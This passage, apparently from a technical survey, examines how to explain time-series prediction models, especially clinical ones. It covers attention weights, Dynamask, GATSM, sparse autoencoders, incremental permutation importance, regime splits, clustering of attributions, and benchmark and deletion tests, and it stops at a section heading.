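Short episodes are at greater risk of being missed. The size penalty fixes the number of marked cells, so the program can unmark an isolated hour and extend a longer block by an hour, which lowers the total penalty by 2λ꜀. It will make this swap unless the error rises by more than 2λ꜀. The map then misses a brief event and marks an hour that did not matter.

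Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the penalty as optional, for users who expect smooth importance or prefer to see it that way. They set λ꜀ to 0 in their hospital test and in two tests on artificial data, and to 1 in a test where a hidden state determines which of two variables matters at each step. According to the transition probabilities in their appendix, one state covers about 90% of the steps and the other usually lasts a single step. A fixed map that always marked the common state's variable would score about 0.925 at separating important from unimportant cells, where 0.5 is chance. Dynamask scored 0.93, so we cannot tell from this score whether it found the brief switches.

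*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* counts smoothness as an advantage. For the two patients whose earlier heat maps changed so much within five minutes, Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave much steadier scores, which rose as circulatory failure approached. The steadier scores are an improvement if the earlier variation was noise, but they could also have missed real changes. An analyst using Dynamask can check for this by refitting the mask with the weight of the smoothness penalty, λ꜀, set to 0. If a short episode appears each time without the penalty and vanishes with it, the penalty is removing that episode from the map.

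### Attention weights as scores

Some models use attention, which calculates weights for time steps or variables as part of every prediction, so reading off the weights takes no extra computation. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built such a model, *RETAIN*, to predict heart failure from the records of 263,683 patients. One recurrent network gives each visit j a weight αⱼ, and these weights add up to 1 across all visits. Another produces a list of weights βⱼ for the numbers that represent the visit's contents. Both networks read the visits from latest to earliest, so all the weights can change when a new visit arrives.

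After this step the model is simple enough to split into parts. The contribution of variable k at visit j is

αⱼ × W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) × x(j, k)

where eₖ is the list of numbers that represents the variable, ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, and W converts the result into evidence for the diagnosis. The visit weight alone shows which visit mattered but not why.

The formula holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the record. Suppose the same diagnosis appears in two visits, with a value of 1 before weighting in each, and the visits' weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The contributions are 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1. If the diagnosis were missing from the first visit, the formula would predict a total of 0.1. But the model might then give the second visit a weight of 0.9, and the total would fall only to 0.9.

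Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, use weights at two stages. At each time step, the model gives every variable a positive weight, with a total of 1, and adds up the weighted variables:

combined input(t) = Σ weight(i, t) × processed value(i, t)

A recurrent layer then carries information forward, and an attention layer weights the time steps. The paper uses these weights to find variables that matter across the whole dataset, recurring patterns such as seasons, and unusual events.

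A variable's contribution here is its weight multiplied by its processed value, so a weight of 0.2 on a value of 10 adds 2, while a weight of 0.8 on a value of 1 adds only 0.8. The time weights are also hard to assign to particular readings, because the recurrent layer mixes in information from earlier hours before the attention layer weights each time step. A high weight at 14:00 may therefore reflect something that happened at noon.

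### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that attention weights do not reliably show why a model made a prediction. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), Jain and Wallace found only a weak relationship between the weights and other measures of importance, and they found very different weights that left the predictions almost unchanged. This can happen in the two-visit example, where both visits are worth 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

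Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They propose four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether attention helps the model at all. Another retrains the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights normally vary. A third freezes the weights and uses them in another model, to see whether they are useful there. The fourth trains a whole model to make similar predictions with different weights. They found such weights, but these did poorly when frozen and reused, so the learned weights contained information that the alternatives lacked.

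*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that researchers should be very careful with attention patterns but can use them to diagnose problems, such as a model that focuses on the wrong part of the input. That seems fair. If different weights can produce the same output, a reader cannot treat a weight of 0.9 as 90% of the reason for it, though the actual weights may still have mattered. Most of this research concerns text. *Explainable Deep Learning* also describes a finding that attention is harder to interpret when the input is a single sequence, as in the hospital model, because the weights then act more like gates that let information through.

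### A model that adds up its own explanation

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, designed a model called GATSM whose prediction is a sum of one term per reading. Each variable has its own curve, which converts a reading into a contribution and is the same at every time step. An attention layer then weights the time steps. With a single set of attention weights,

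prediction(t) = Σ a(t, u) × gᵢ(x(i, u))

where the sum runs over all variables i and all times u up to t, gᵢ is the curve for variable i, and a(t, u) is the weight of time u for the prediction at t.

The curve gᵢ is a global explanation, and a(t, u) shows which time steps mattered for one prediction. Their product is a time-dependent local explanation. For example, if gᵢ is 6 at a heart rate of 140, that reading contributes 3 in an hour with a weight of 0.5 and 0.6 in an hour with a weight of 0.1. Computing these explanations doesn't require removing or estimating anything, and the global and local explanations cannot contradict each other.

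With one set of weights, however, every variable at 14:00 gets the same multiplier. For a patient on a ventilator, the model could not learn to ignore heart rate at that hour while still using blood pressure. GATSM can loosen this restriction by using several sets of weights, each with its own scaling of the variables. The terms add up exactly to the prediction, but because the weights depend on the readings, as in RETAIN, a reading's term does not show how much the prediction would change without that reading.

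A hospital would also have to replace its existing model, possibly with a less accurate one. GATSM explained 58% of the variance in an air quality dataset, compared with 71% for a transformer. For hospital mortality, GATSM, the transformer and several models that used only the latest readings were about equally accurate, which suggests that the patients' history added little in that dataset.

### From cells to clinical patterns

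All of these methods except GATSM's curves score every cell or time step. A 48-hour stay with 135 variables has 6,480 cells, and the map doesn't show that a falling blood pressure and a rising lactate level belong to the same episode of shock. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) group cells into patterns that recur across patients.

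A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another model's internal values from a small number of active units. Researchers have used it mainly on language models, where each unit often corresponds to a recognisable concept. In this version, each of 1,280 units has a short list of variables and up to four time windows of the form

g(t) = exp( −(t − μ)² / 2σ² )

where μ is the centre of the window and σ its width. The network calculates the centres separately for each patient. The same pattern can therefore appear at hour 6 in one stay and at hour 30 in another, and an analyst can count it across a dataset without the blurring that affects an average by clock hour. A separate network then selects the windows that best account for each prediction.

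A language model named each unit using examples of patients in whom it was active. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 names, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. In another test, a language model turned either the patterns or the highest-scoring cells into written explanations. A majority of the clinicians usually preferred the patterns to cells chosen by integrated gradients for describing clinical concepts, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness to the model. Much of the patterns' advantage came from the names. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, the patterns no longer clearly beat the cell scores.

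The patterns depend partly on the training run, since matching units shared about 77% of their variables after a complete retraining. The method also depends on the model keeping information about different variables separate. In deletion tests, it did better than the cell-based methods on four of five models, but it did much worse than integrated gradients on the fifth, which mixes the variables more thoroughly.

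Yeo and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the short lists of variables, the deletion score fell by 58% to 75%. Removing the time windows and the grouping by organ system barely changed the score but made the patterns much harder to read. The evidence that the model relies on a pattern's variables is therefore stronger than the evidence that it relies on them during the hours shown.

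## Averages over shorter spans, regimes and groups of similar explanations

Analysts can average importance maps over a recent period, over hours of the same type, or over predictions with similar explanations. A hospital then doesn't have to work through thousands of maps, one for each prediction, or rely on a single overall average that can hide the hours that matter. These smaller averages still reduce noise, but analysts have to choose the boundaries between groups.

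### Permutation importance as a running average

Some models keep learning as new data arrive, so a score calculated once soon goes out of date. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, turned permutation importance into a running average for such models. At each step t, the software replaces variable j in the newest record with a value from an earlier record and measures how much the error rises:

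λ(j, t) = error with the earlier value − error with the actual value

It then updates the importance score:

φ(j, t) = (1 − α) × φ(j, t − 1) + α × λ(j, t)

The smoothing parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation. Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.7 risk of death and the patient dies, which counts as 1. If the patient's heart rate were replaced with an earlier patient's, the model would have given 0.4. The error rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so λ, the increase, is 0.3. If the score for heart rate was 0.200 and α is 0.01, the new score is 0.99 × 0.200 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.201. Like TempShap's attributions, these scores can't be computed until the outcome is known.

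To imitate a window of N observations, the analyst sets

α = 2 / (N + 1)

If the values of λ are independent with variance σ², the variance of the running average settles at σ² × α / (2 − α). Substituting the formula for α gives σ²/N, which is also the variance of a plain average of N observations.

A small α gives steady scores that react late. If a variable's importance suddenly jumps, the running average has covered 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the jump after n more observations:

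| α | Window N | Observations to cover half the jump | To cover 90% | Standard deviation (single observation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 7 | 22 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 69 | 230 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 693 | 2,302 | 0.02 |

For a unit with one outcome per hour, an α of 0.001 would take 96 days to register 90% of the change, and an α of 0.01 would take about 10 days. The same delay affects models retrained on a sliding window. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) retrained models this way on COVID-19 records and attributes late jumps in their coefficients to the length of the window.

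### When the target function switches

Fumagalli and colleagues tested iPFI on an artificial stream of 20,000 loan applications. The correct decision depended on salary and age for the first 10,000, and on education and age after that. The model was a random forest that updated with every application. Its iPFI scores shifted soon after the switch and stayed close to permutation importance recalculated over fixed intervals. Commission also scored high, although the decision rule did not use it, because the model had learned to rely on commission, which depended on salary.

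The error measure adds up the differences between the two sets of scores over all variables. In this test, the slower setting had the lower median error both before and after the switch, because 10,000 observations left it plenty of time to catch up. In another test, the switch came after 15,000 observations and left only 5,000:

| Test | α | Median error before switch | Median error after switch |
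|---|---|---|---|
| Switch after 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Switch after 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.116 | 0.027 |
| Later switch, other functions | 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.246 |
| Later switch, other functions | 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.077 |

The best setting therefore depends on how long the analyst expects each regime to last.

Drawing replacement values equally from all past records works only while the inputs keep the same distribution. The paper's alternative stores a fixed number of records and replaces one at random whenever a new record arrives, so recent values are more likely to be drawn. On electricity price data, the researchers swapped the values of the most important variable with those of another. The median error rose from 0.041 to 0.353 with equal draws, because the old values now lay outside the data support, but stayed at 0.037 with mostly recent draws.

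*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) applies the same smoothing to SAGE values. The paper compares this method with recalculating SAGE over a sliding window, using artificial streams with known importance scores. With a window of 500, frequent switches and equal computation, the mean squared error was 0.034 for iSAGE and 0.248 for the sliding window. After a switch, the sliding window tests the new model on old records whose outcomes followed the old rule. The sliding window still reached the correct scores sooner in some tests, probably because it eventually drops old records completely, while a running average only reduces their weight.

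Few methods of this kind exist. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) lists iPFI, iSAGE and DeltaSHAP, a 2025 method that explains changes in a prediction over time, for example in patient monitoring. Stefanowski notes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) that most standard methods still assume a fixed model and fixed data.

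### Changes in the model and changes in the data

A rising iPFI score can mean that the model has learned to rely more on a variable or that the data have changed. To separate the two, an analyst can apply both the old and the new model to both the old and the new data. Suppose a hospital retrains a linear model between January and June. The slope for heart rate rises from 2 to 3, and heart rate's typical distance from its mean rises from 1 to 2. The mean absolute attributions are:

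| | January data | June data |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 2 | 4 |
| June model | 3 | 6 |

Importance rises from 2 to 6. If the data change first, they account for 2 of the 4 points and retraining for the other 2. If retraining comes first, it accounts for 1 point and the data for 3. A Shapley value averages over both orders, giving 2.5 points to the data and 1.5 to retraining. A hospital that explains only its current model on current data has just the 2 and the 6, so it cannot make this split.

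*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compares fixed and retrained models on payment data. Ozechi trained one fraud detector on the earliest 60% of transactions and another on each of four later windows. In each window, the distributions of between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed, but tests found no change in how the inputs related to fraud. The fixed detector's explanations hardly changed in structure, and the five most important inputs' share of importance fell only from 18% to 17%.

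Ozechi then replaced the five most important inputs with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. For the retrained detectors, the top inputs from the old detector's explanations affected the score less than those from new explanations. The gap stayed about the same from window to window, which suggests that it came from replacing the model rather than from the explanations getting older. The five inputs carried less than a fifth of the importance, so the test covers only a small part of each explanation.

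Retraining does not always change the ranking of variables. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) updated an industrial model of flue gas several times while both the data and their relationship to the target were changing. The order of the most important variables stayed nearly the same, although their importance scores varied.

The data can also change in ways that don't show up in any single variable. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives the model f = xz + y + z as an example. If each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x and z are always equal in January and always opposite in June, the average prediction falls from 1 to −1 even though no variable's own distribution has changed.

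Two other papers look for the inputs responsible for such changes. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) pairs records from before and after a shift, then uses Shapley values to divide the change in a fixed model's prediction among the inputs that shifted. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) tests which inputs account for a change in the model's error.

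SHAP's background records can be a third source of change. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed background with recent records, such as those from the last six months. This keeps the comparison relevant to current applicants, but maps from different months no longer share a background. A study of change over time therefore also needs maps computed with a fixed background.

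### Splitting by regime

If an input marks the regime, such as whether a patient is on a ventilator, the analyst can average the explanations for each regime separately. Otherwise, the analyst needs a rule or a statistical model to identify the regime.

*Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion of Social Sentiment* (2026) puts days with above-median volatility in one regime and the rest in the other. It uses this simple rule because learned regimes could overfit a short training period. A median split also makes the two groups equal in size, although real crises rarely make up half of all days.

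A hidden Markov model instead treats the series as switching between a few unobserved states, with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) fits one to a measure of global financial stress and assigns each date to a calm or a crisis regime. It then trims the two samples to the same length so that sample size cannot cause a difference between them.

Sample size affects importance scores too, especially when the analyst averages signed attributions and then takes the absolute value. Suppose a variable's attributions are noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The absolute value of their average will typically be about 0.008 over 10,000 calm hours and 0.08 over 100 crisis hours, so the variable would look ten times as important in the crisis.

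The states may also mean something other than their names suggest. *ASRI* (2026) compared models with two, three and four states for an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets and kept three. It found that the states partly tracked a long-term trend, and it treats the labels as an aid to interpretation. In each state, the probability of staying for another step was above 0.97, so an average episode lasts more than 33 steps. A year of daily data would contain about eleven episodes at most, and even a regime with hundreds of days may include only three or four separate crises.

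The way data is split can cause part of the difference in feature importance between the resulting groups. *RegimeFolio* (2025) divides stock market data by volatility and reports that momentum indicators had the highest SHAP importance in calm periods, while volatility measures became crucial in crises. But volatility probably varies more in crises, which would make its attributions larger even if the model were the same in both periods.

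The most serious mistake is to choose the split after looking at the attributions. Suppose 100 attributions are pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst calls the upper half one regime and the lower half another, their averages will be about +0.8 and −0.8, roughly 13 standard errors apart. Picking a split date from a plot of attributions is a milder form of the same mistake. Trying many splits has a similar effect. With 20 unrelated splits and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

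An analyst can avoid this by defining the regimes from the inputs or the calendar before calculating any attributions. The analyst can also choose the split using some patients and measure the difference in others. Dividing the data by hour instead of by patient would not work as well, because neighbouring 24-hour windows share most of their data.

### Grouping similar maps

Clustering can group predictions by the similarity of their explanations. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calculates SHAP values for every prediction, then repeatedly merges the predictions whose values are most similar. All SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, so differences in the attributions for heart rate and blood pressure are directly comparable. If the raw measurements were clustered instead, the groups would depend on the units chosen for each feature.

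Suppose these are the attributions for four patients, in percentage points of risk above the average:

| Patient | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The rows form the attribution matrix. The straight-line distance between A and B is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, and the distance between C and D is the same. Every other pair is more than 10 apart, so the procedure merges A with B and C with D. The cluster averages are (7.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 8.5). The overall average, (4, 4.5), is not close to any of the four patients' rows.

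For maps with a time axis, this distance ignores how far apart two lags are. If one map's only nonzero score is a 1 at lag 3 and another's is a 1 at lag 4, the maps are √2 apart, the same as if the second score were at lag 20. Summing scores over blocks of hours or aligning the maps on an event before computing the distance would bring similar patterns closer together. The analyst can also divide each map by its total size, which groups patients by the reasons for their predicted risk, regardless of how high it is.

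*Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (2024) clustered the same data both by the raw series and by the attributions. Clustering by the raw series made patterns in the series clearer, but the patterns in the attributions mostly disappeared. Clusters of attributions do not prove that the model uses different rules for each cluster, because they can reflect the inputs alone. For example, a linear model with fixed weights will produce two clusters of SHAP values if the patients form two groups.

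Clustering software returns groups whether or not any exist, and *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (2025) points out that there may be no correct grouping to compare them with. Several checks can help:

- **Separation.** *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) discards results in which distances within clusters are similar to distances between them. The threshold needs care, because cutting a single bell-shaped group in half along one variable already explains 64% of its variance. A fairer comparison is with clusters found in simulated data that have the same averages and correlations but no groups.
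- **Repetition.** The analyst can cluster two separate sets of patients and see whether the same average maps appear. It also helps to count the patients in each cluster, since one long stay can supply hundreds of nearly identical maps.
- **Other views.** Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, plot each map as a point in two dimensions. They use several projection methods because a popular one, UMAP, can create artefacts when its settings are wrong.

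The 2018 paper suggests comparing attribution methods by how much of the variation in the model's output their clusters explain. This is a poor test of whether the clusters are useful. In the example, the clusters explain 98% of the variance in the attributions but only 20% of the variance in total risk, because the two pairs have similar risks for different reasons, which a doctor would want to know.

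### Showing the spread next to the average

An analyst who does not want to split the data can still report how much the individual explanations differ alongside their average. *KASPER* (2025) reports Shapley values for a stock price model this way. In its three regimes, one price variable scores 0.016 ± 0.014, 0.039 ± 0.017 and 0.083 ± 0.021. Readers need to know what the ± values measure. If they are standard deviations between predictions, many predictions in the first regime have attributions similar to those in the second. The averages may still differ reliably, since with 100 independent predictions, a standard deviation of 0.014 gives a standard error of only 0.0014.

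RHALE, the method by Gkolemis and colleagues, averages the model's local slopes over records near each value of an input, then adds up these averages from left to right to draw an effect curve. It shows the standard deviation of the slopes as a band around the curve. In the earlier formula where the effect of x₂ reverses, the average curve is flat, but the edges of the band are the lines 5x₂ and −5x₂. A second panel shows the slopes clustered at −5 and +5. Without this panel, a reader could not tell two opposite groups from slopes spread evenly around zero.

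RHALE also decides how wide each averaging interval should be. With the usual settings, it minimises

Σ (1 − 0.2 × share of records in the interval) × variance of the slopes × width

and requires each interval to hold at least a twentieth of the records. The variance term favours cuts where the effect changes, and the factor in brackets favours wide intervals when several divisions fit about equally well. In the test with 60 samples, RHALE used six intervals where the average effect curved and one where it was constant. With time of day as the input, it could divide the day into periods in the same way. However, it places the boundaries by looking at the slopes, so differences between the periods would need checking on new data.

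The φ-Table by Kim and colleagues reports each input's importance and direction, a confidence interval for the direction, and two scores for the whole table, fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear summary reproduces. Stability measures how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the records. For a power plant model, fidelity was 0.98 and every leading input had a clear direction. For a bicycle rental model, fidelity was 0.40, and the confidence intervals for 36% of the leading inputs included zero. A housing model had a fidelity of about 0.78, but resampling changed its coefficients by an average of 65% of their overall size.

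Low fidelity can be a reason to try splitting the average. For the earlier model with the alternating slope, a single table for all hours has a fidelity of 0, while separate tables for even and odd hours have coefficients of 1 and −1 and a fidelity of 1. Splitting by time would not help if the low fidelity came from a U-shaped effect.

Kim and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals do not account for selecting the inputs by SHAP value. The formulas also assume independent records, so the intervals would probably be too narrow for overlapping windows of hospital data. Resampling whole patients would be safer.

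### Testing which hours and which order matter

A static map can show more about time if it gives each variable a window instead of a single score. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* does this with a method called TIME, which addresses up to three questions about each variable.

TIME first tests whether a variable matters at all by swapping its whole history between patients and checking whether the error rises. To find which hours matter, it runs a binary search for the longest stretch at the start of the record, and then at the end, that it can swap with almost no effect. The setting used in the hospital test limits each stretch to 2.5% of the variable's total importance. The hours in between are the important window. TIME then tests whether the order of the values matters by shuffling the hours inside the window separately for each patient. If the error does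 not rise, the model may be using something like the average or the maximum, while a rise suggests that it uses a trend.

Each answer comes with a p-value:

p = (1 + shuffles with an error no higher than the original) / (1 + all shuffles)

TIME tests a variable's window only if the variable as a whole passes its own test, and it controls the expected share of discoveries that are false. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

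On artificial data, TIME found 93% of the relevant variables, and about 4% of the variables it reported were irrelevant. SAGE, applied to single time steps, found 81%, and 19% of those it reported were irrelevant. However, the data suited TIME because each variable had exactly one relevant window.

The paper also applied TIME to a recurrent network for the 48-hour mortality task in Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark. TIME selected 31 of the 76 inputs, and nearly all their windows covered the most recent hours. For some inputs, the order of the values mattered. A network retrained on only these inputs and windows scored 0.836 at separating patients who died from those who survived, compared with 0.838 for the original. Networks trained on 31 random inputs with random windows averaged 0.801. TIME's selection therefore kept nearly all the useful information, but random selections also did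 fairly well, which shows that much of the record is redundant.

TIME needs records of equal length, aligned in time, and it assumes one continuous window per variable. If a model used only the first and last three hours of heart rate, the search would return the whole 48 hours. It would also return the whole span for the daily alarm that can come at any hour, unless the analyst first aligned the records on the alarm.

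## Experiments where the right answer is known, and deletion tests

Nobody has the correct importance map for a hospital's neural network, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They either build artificial data where they know which cells matter, or remove from real data the cells that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Methods that do well on one kind of test often do badly on the other.

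### Planted signals

An artificial record starts as random noise. The researcher adds a pattern to some of its cells, makes the label depend on that pattern, and trains a model to predict the label. This dependence is the planted signal, and a good map should mark the cells that carry it.

A map's precision is the share of its marked cells that carry the signal, and its recall is the share of signal cells that it marks. Suppose 4 of a record's 96 cells carry the signal. A map that marks 8 cells, including 3 of the 4, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 3/4. Most methods give each cell a graded score, so researchers try every cut-off for marking cells and report the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. A perfect map has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC of about the share of signal cells, which is 0.04 in this example.

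In 2020, Ismail and colleagues built 70 datasets this way, combining ten layouts of signal cells with seven kinds of background noise. Each record had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In some layouts the signal filled a box in the middle of the record, and in others the box moved from record to record. Other layouts had a few relevant variables at most time steps, or most variables relevant for a short time. They explained only networks that were more than 95% accurate, so a poor map could not be due to an inaccurate model.

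Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable there. If 10 of 50 variables carry the signal at some step and a map marks all 50, its recall at that step is 100% and its precision is 20%. The type of network mattered more than the explanation method. For the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, removing the top-ranked cells hurt accuracy about as much as removing random ones. TSR, the rescaling remedy in the same paper, clearly improved plain gradients, raising their AUPRC from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving one, but the maps were still far from correct.

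### When the relevant variable switches

*What went wrong and when?*, the paper that introduced FIT, planted a signal in its State data. The system switches between two hidden states, and the outcome depends on one variable in the first state and on another in the second, so no static importance map can be right in both.

The paper counts only the relevant variable's reading at the moment of a switch as correct. By this standard FIT had an AUPRC of 0.171, and seven other methods scored between 0.023 and 0.041. Gradient and attention methods often marked the right variable but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted, which counted as an error.

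Continuing to mark the current state's variable is an error only if the question is why the prediction changed. The outcome depends on that variable at every step, so a map of what each prediction relies on should keep marking it. The choice of question can reverse the ranking of methods. On Switch-Feature, a harder version of the State data, FIT's paper reports an AUPRC of 0.159 for FIT and 0.045 for integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues used data of the same name and reported a precision score of 0.918 for integrated gradients and only 0.522 for FIT. The two papers summarise precision differently, but the ranking probably reversed mainly because the later test counts the relevant variable as correct at every step.

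Leung and colleagues tested delayed effects with simpler data. In the Spike data from FIT's paper, the label changes from 0 to 1 as soon as a spike appears in one of three variables. Leung and colleagues added a version in which the label changes two steps later. These are the AUPRC scores:

| Method | No delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
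| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same step, so it could not find the delayed spike and ranked the correct reading 168th on average. WinIT found the spike once its window covered three predictions, the current one and the next two.

Dynamask's scores near 0.5 are probably an artefact of how the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually calculated. Dynamask pushes its weights towards 0 or 1, so many cells tie for first place. Suppose 100 cells tie and only one is correct. The precision is 0.01, but the usual calculation draws a straight line from a precision of 1 down to 0.01, which gives an area of about 0.505. On the State data, Dynamask had the highest AUPRC, 0.278. When Leung and colleagues recalculated the area without drawing lines between points, Dynamask's score fell to 0.038 and the other methods' scores hardly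 changed.

In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) notes that researchers currently create artificial data from scratch for each study, and offers a software package that generates records and tracks the signal cells. Shared software would make results easier to compare, but researchers would still have to decide which cells count as correct.

### Two signals at different lags

Zhao and colleagues used records with 8 variables and 24 time steps, and made the target depend on one variable at lags 8–11 and on another at lags 16–19. They number lags from the oldest reading, so lags 16–19 are the more recent ones. TempShap ranked these two variables above the other six and put the centres of their lag profiles at 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5.

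They then compared TempShap with other methods on slightly narrower signals, at lags 8–10 and 16–18:

| Method | Both variables ranked on top | Earlier signal (true centre 9) | Later signal (true centre 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for whole variables | yes | no time given | no time given |
| WindowSHAP | no ranking | not separated | not separated |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | no | 13.0 | 11.5 |
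| PAX-TS | yes | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| TempShap | yes | 9.4 | 16.4 |

Whole-variable scores cannot show when a variable matters, however accurate the estimates are. WindowSHAP failed because Zhao and colleagues gave it blocks of time that each covered all the variables. Separate blocks for each variable might have distinguished the two signals. GroupSegment-SHAP put the signals in the wrong order. Both of TempShap's errors are towards 11.5, the middle of the window, as would happen if small random scores at the other lags pulled the centres inwards.

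These data were easier than real data because values at successive steps were independent, so only the planted lags carried the signal. In a real heart-rate series, a model could use neighbouring readings instead.

In another dataset, the signal shrank by 15% with each forecast step, and TempShap's horizon profile followed the decline. Zhao and colleagues also checked their method on real data. For a linear forecaster, a simple formula gives the exact Shapley values of the forecast, and TempShap's sampling procedure reproduced them for weather, oil temperature and exchange rates. This match confirms that the software computes Shapley values correctly, but not that Shapley values are the right explanation.

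### Two copies of one signal

Hospital data often contain redundant inputs, such as two sensors that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a model's forecast is the average of two identical inputs, both equal to 1, and the true outcome is also 1. Replacing one input with a baseline of 0 lowers the forecast to 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Replacing both gives an error of 1. Testing each input separately and adding the results therefore gives the pair a total importance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the importance found by removing both together.

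Shapley values recover the rest of the pair's value. Whichever input is revealed first reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, a gain of 0.75, and revealing the other adds 0.25. Averaging the gains over both orders gives each input 0.5, for a total of 1.

If the inputs have a correlation of ρ instead of being identical, and the outcome is still their average, removing one at a time credits the pair with this share of its joint value:

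1 / (1 + ρ)

Zhao and colleagues ran this test on trained networks, using two equally noisy copies of one signal and six irrelevant variables. The table shows the share of the pair's joint value that each method credited, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Correlation of the copies | Formula, one at a time | Measured, one at a time | Measured, Shapley values for cells |
|---|---|---|---|
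| 0.98 | 51% | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 56% | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

When correlation was strong, Shapley values accounted for about all of the joint value, while single removals accounted for about half. When correlation was weak, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

The result holds only when the players are cells. When Zhao and colleagues treated whole variables as players and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair got 347% of its joint value, and the split between the two copies was uneven and changed from run to run. Hiding the whole history of one copy while the other stays visible produces records that never occur in the data. Shapley values have a fixed sum only over all players, so the credit a pair receives depends on how the analyst divides the input.

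### How a deletion test works

Real data contain no planted cells, so researchers usually run a deletion test. They rank the cells of a record by importance, replace the top few with a reference value, run the model again, and continue down the ranking. If the output changes quickly, the explanation method has presumably found cells the model relies on.

The result needs a comparison, such as deleting cells in random order or starting from the bottom of the ranking. The degradation score uses the reverse order:

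DS = average over steps of (probability after deleting the least important cells − probability after deleting the most important cells)

where the probability is the one for the class that the model originally predicted. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the order made no difference. Sarpong and Commey describe a related pair of measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top cells go, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top cells stay. They point out that the various measures of whether a map reflects the model are not equivalent.

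A random order is an easy baseline to beat. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions on 30 sales series picked at random from 174,685. On average, the attributions beat a random order both when the researchers deleted cells in order of importance and when they added them back in that order. For deletion, however, the standard deviation between series was about as large as the average advantage. If the advantages followed a bell curve, the attributions would do worse than a random order on about one series in six.

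A steep drop in accuracy does not prove that a map is correct, either. Ismail and colleagues knew which cells held the signal, and they found that the methods with the steepest drops usually had the lowest precision and recall. On real data, accuracy may fall because the altered records look strange to the model. They found this pattern even though they had removed that common source of error by drawing replacements from the same noise that had generated the records.

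Autocorrelation also complicates deletion tests, because later readings carry much of the same information as the deleted one. FIT's paper therefore repeats the last reading before the deleted one. According to Leung and colleagues, this repetition continues to the end of the record, so deleting a reading at hour 5 of a 48-hour stay overwrites 44 readings, while deleting one at hour 46 overwrites 3. This favors methods that mark early readings as important.

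Leung and colleagues compared this rule with one that stops overwriting once the variable has changed by more than one standard deviation, and another that also fixes the total number of overwritten readings. WinIT ranked first under all three rules. Gradient methods, which tend to mark recent readings as important, swapped ranks with several methods based on removing inputs.

### Positive and negative effects that cancel

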